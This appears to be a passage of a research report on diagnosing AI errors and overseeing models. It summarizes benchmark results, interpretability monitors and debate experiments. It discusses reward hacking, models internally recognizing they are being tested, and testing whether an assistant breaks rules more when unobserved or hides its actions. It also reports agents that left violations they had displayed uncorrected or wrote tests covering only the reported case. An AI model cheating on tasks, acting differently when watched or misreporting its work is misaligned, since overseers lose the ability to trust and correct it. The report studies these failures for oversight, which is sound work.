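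The general duty describes the purpose of the logs but does not list the data they must contain. A provider might therefore argue that times, errors and model versions are enough, although such a log would not show whether clause 21 reached the model. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls falls short, because many serious failures come from how people and the system divide the work, including whether anyone exercised oversight. That is a reasonable view of what a useful log needs, but it is less clear that Article 12 requires it.

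### Ignored evidence

An overseer has to change the evidence to test whether a passage influenced the answer, because neither a perfect log nor a citation proves that it did. The overseer could take a sample of past questions, edit the decisive passage in each so that the right answer changes, and count how often the model's answer changes with it. Somebody has to check every edit for leftover clues, such as a summary on a lease's cover page. If the model can take actions, the test should run in a copy of the system, because otherwise the model might send a real notice to a tenant's landlord. The overseer also has to read the cases where the answer stayed the same, since the model may have had good reason to distrust the edited passage.

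An engineer who mistakes ignored evidence for missing evidence will probably make the search return more documents. This can make the problem worse by adding text that competes with clause 21. Removing irrelevant pages is more promising. So is having the model list the applicable rules before it answers, which raised the solving rate on CL-bench.

### Mishandled evidence

A test that changes the evidence can give false reassurance about a misreading. Suppose the assistant reads "before 30 June" as "after 30 June" and wrongly answers "no" about a March departure. If the overseer changes the date to 1 March, the exception no longer covers that departure and the right answer becomes "no". But the assistant now reads the clause as "after 1 March" and answers "yes". The overseer sees the answer change with the evidence, even though both answers are wrong.

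To detect this error, a reviewer must be able to work out the answer from clauses 4 and 21, preferably before reading the assistant's reply, which could otherwise influence the review.

Most people could check the lease this way, but few could do it for a network of 20 interacting genes. Software can sometimes do part of the reviewer's work. The models that Gogleva and colleagues tested did far better when given the results to expect from each fault. A tool that calculates these expected results would therefore help more than allowing more experiments, at least for agents that have already collected the decisive results.

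### When the user's instruction is incomplete

A user's request is also evidence of what the user needs, though it doesn't always state that need fully. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most payments that time out have gone through, with only the response lost. If an agent builds exactly what the owner asked for, the shop will charge some customers twice.

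Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each has five requirements that an agent can discover from the project's files, records or experiments. The opening instruction covers at most two of them, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none. The agent can make up to four submissions, and after a failed one, a simulated user describes one harmful consequence. The table shows how often five of the 12 models met all five requirements.

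| Model | Follows the instruction literally, first try | Treats it as evidence, first try | Treats it as evidence, four tries | Has the full specification, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |

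Telling the models to treat the request as evidence helped, but on their first try the eight strongest still scored 53 to 67 points lower than they did with the full specification.

The researchers then audited 100 failures from all 12 models and assigned each failure one main cause. They concluded that in 72 of the failures, the agent had mishandled evidence about the true requirements. They use "mishandled" more broadly than this report does, as the five causes of those 72 failures show.

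| What the agent did | Failures | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a rule documented in the project with its own | 25 | Mishandled, or missing if it never opened the document |
| Ran a check that displayed the violation, but never corrected it | 21 | Ignored or mishandled |
| Fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 | Mishandled |
| Followed the user's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10 | Any of the three, depending on whether it read and used the records |
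| Never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5 | Missing |

Four more agents broke a requirement they had already met. The remaining 24 failed in more basic ways, such as repeating the same tool call, and 14 of those were small Qwen and Gemma models. The 21 agents that displayed a violation and didn't correct it resemble those described earlier that noticed a missing gene and kept their answer. The paper describes these agents as overruling the evidence, but the lack of an edit doesn't show whether the displayed result influenced them.

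User feedback often failed to fix an error because the user reported a symptom and the agent still had to infer the rule. The eight strongest models fixed 45% of the reported problems in the next submission and another 15% in the one after, but left 40% unfixed in both. When the specification stated the requirements behind that 40%, the same models met 84% of them. In one task, the user complained that a program did not release its connection after it finished reading a response. The rule also required the program to release the connection when a response failed or when it stopped reading partway through. In 11 of the audited failures, the agent fixed only the reported case and then wrote tests that covered only that case, so an overseer who relied on the agent's tests would miss the remaining errors.

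Planning did not solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues had three models investigate the project and write a full plan before changing anything. The share of tasks completed on the first try stayed at 3.1% for one model and fell from 21.9% to 17.2% and from 25.0% to 21.9% for the other two. The agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

### Why neither failure shows intent

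Suppose the tenants' service requires the assistant to get a tenant's approval before writing to her landlord, and the assistant writes without that approval. If the rule was never in the assistant's context, the incident is little evidence of whether the assistant follows such rules. The service should supply the rule and test the assistant again.

If the rule was in the context and the assistant discussed it in its trace, the incident is evidence that stating the rule does not reliably make the assistant follow it. Repeating the rule may not be enough. Until someone finds out why the assistant went ahead, it would be safer to have software block any letter that the tenant hasn't approved.

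Neither case shows that the assistant intended to break the rule. An assistant that saw the rule may have misread it, or thought that a later instruction replaced it. In the audit, 21 agents left a displayed violation uncorrected, and many of them had nothing obvious to gain from doing so. Missing evidence does not rule out intent either, because an agent could avoid opening a policy file that might forbid what it is about to do.

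Evidence of intent has to come from a pattern across several runs. An overseer could test whether the assistant breaks the rule mainly when doing so helps it complete its task, whether it breaks the rule more often when it seems unobserved, and whether it hides the letter afterward. Silence alone is weak evidence of concealment, because a model that doesn't disclose a conflict may not have recognized it.

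### Internal readouts as monitors

One reason to look inside a model is to judge its intent. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) notes that investigations of misconduct often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what it was thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

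One alternative is to translate internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a model together. One turns a list of internal values into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the values from that description alone. The more information the description preserves, the better the reconstruction can be. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this. The researchers corroborated these findings with other methods. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

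Simpler detectors look for a particular internal signal. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that a clear signal accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on its task. The company built probes that detect this signal. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to find harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

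Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defense. That seems right for misconduct, and there is even less reason to rely on them to catch ordinary errors. If an assistant honestly misreads clause 21, there is no plan to cheat for a monitor to detect. A readout might also mention the clause even if the clause didn't influence the answer. For now, readouts are more useful for choosing which answers to test or review than for deciding which to trust.

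### When the overseer lacks evidence or skill

An overseer can make the same kinds of error as the model. Some evidence on what helps comes from research on debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. In some experiments the debaters can read a passage that the judge cannot, so the judge lacks evidence. In others the judge has the same material as the debaters but may lack the skill to use it.

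*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier results. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when a passage was hidden from the judge, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly when no passage was hidden. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate without a hidden passage helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

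Debate therefore seems to work best when it brings the judge information. If the judge only lacks a document that someone could provide, providing it would be simpler than holding a debate. The hidden passage is useful in experiments because it stands in for expertise that a judge can't acquire in the time available.

Carro and colleagues tested debate without hidden passages on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the human judges were not experts. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a comparison called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer while the judge asked it questions. Accuracy there went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that was not statistically significant.

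This is encouraging but modest evidence for debate. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 judges, and chance could easily produce a nine-point gap between the final scores of groups that size. The debate group also began below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. Scores on related questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not a statistically significant change, although Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to those questions.

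Results for AI judges were mixed. In one test, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Both models had answered most of the questions correctly before the debate, so they probably knew many of the relevant facts. If the debate misled Claude, the error would be closer to mishandled evidence than to missing evidence. The debate may have given the human judges new facts, improved their reasoning, or both, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

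Weighted voting among several human judges raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining AI judges significantly improved theirs. Discussion among judges could even do harm. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in more varied panels, so finding judges with different strengths is probably better than adding copies of the same judge.

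### Whether error rates are enough

To choose between two finished systems, overseers mostly need to know how often each is wrong on questions like those it will face. A tenant who loses money because of bad advice is no better off if the assistant misread her lease than if it never saw the clause. Diagnosing errors also takes work, and a measured error rate is more reliable than most labels for causes.

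An error rate does not show what to change. A team that knew only the error rate might have adopted the checklist that Wei and colleagues gave their search agent, though the checklist barely reduced total errors. An error rate can also become misleading when conditions change. An assistant that answers from memory may do well on standard leases but fail when a landlord uses unusual terms.

Overseers can sometimes skip the diagnosis by trying several repairs on the same questions and keeping whichever lowers the error rate most. This is sensible when the repairs are quick and easy, such as changing a search setting or shortening the context. It works badly when a repair requires retraining a model, or when most of the wrong answers need two repairs at once.
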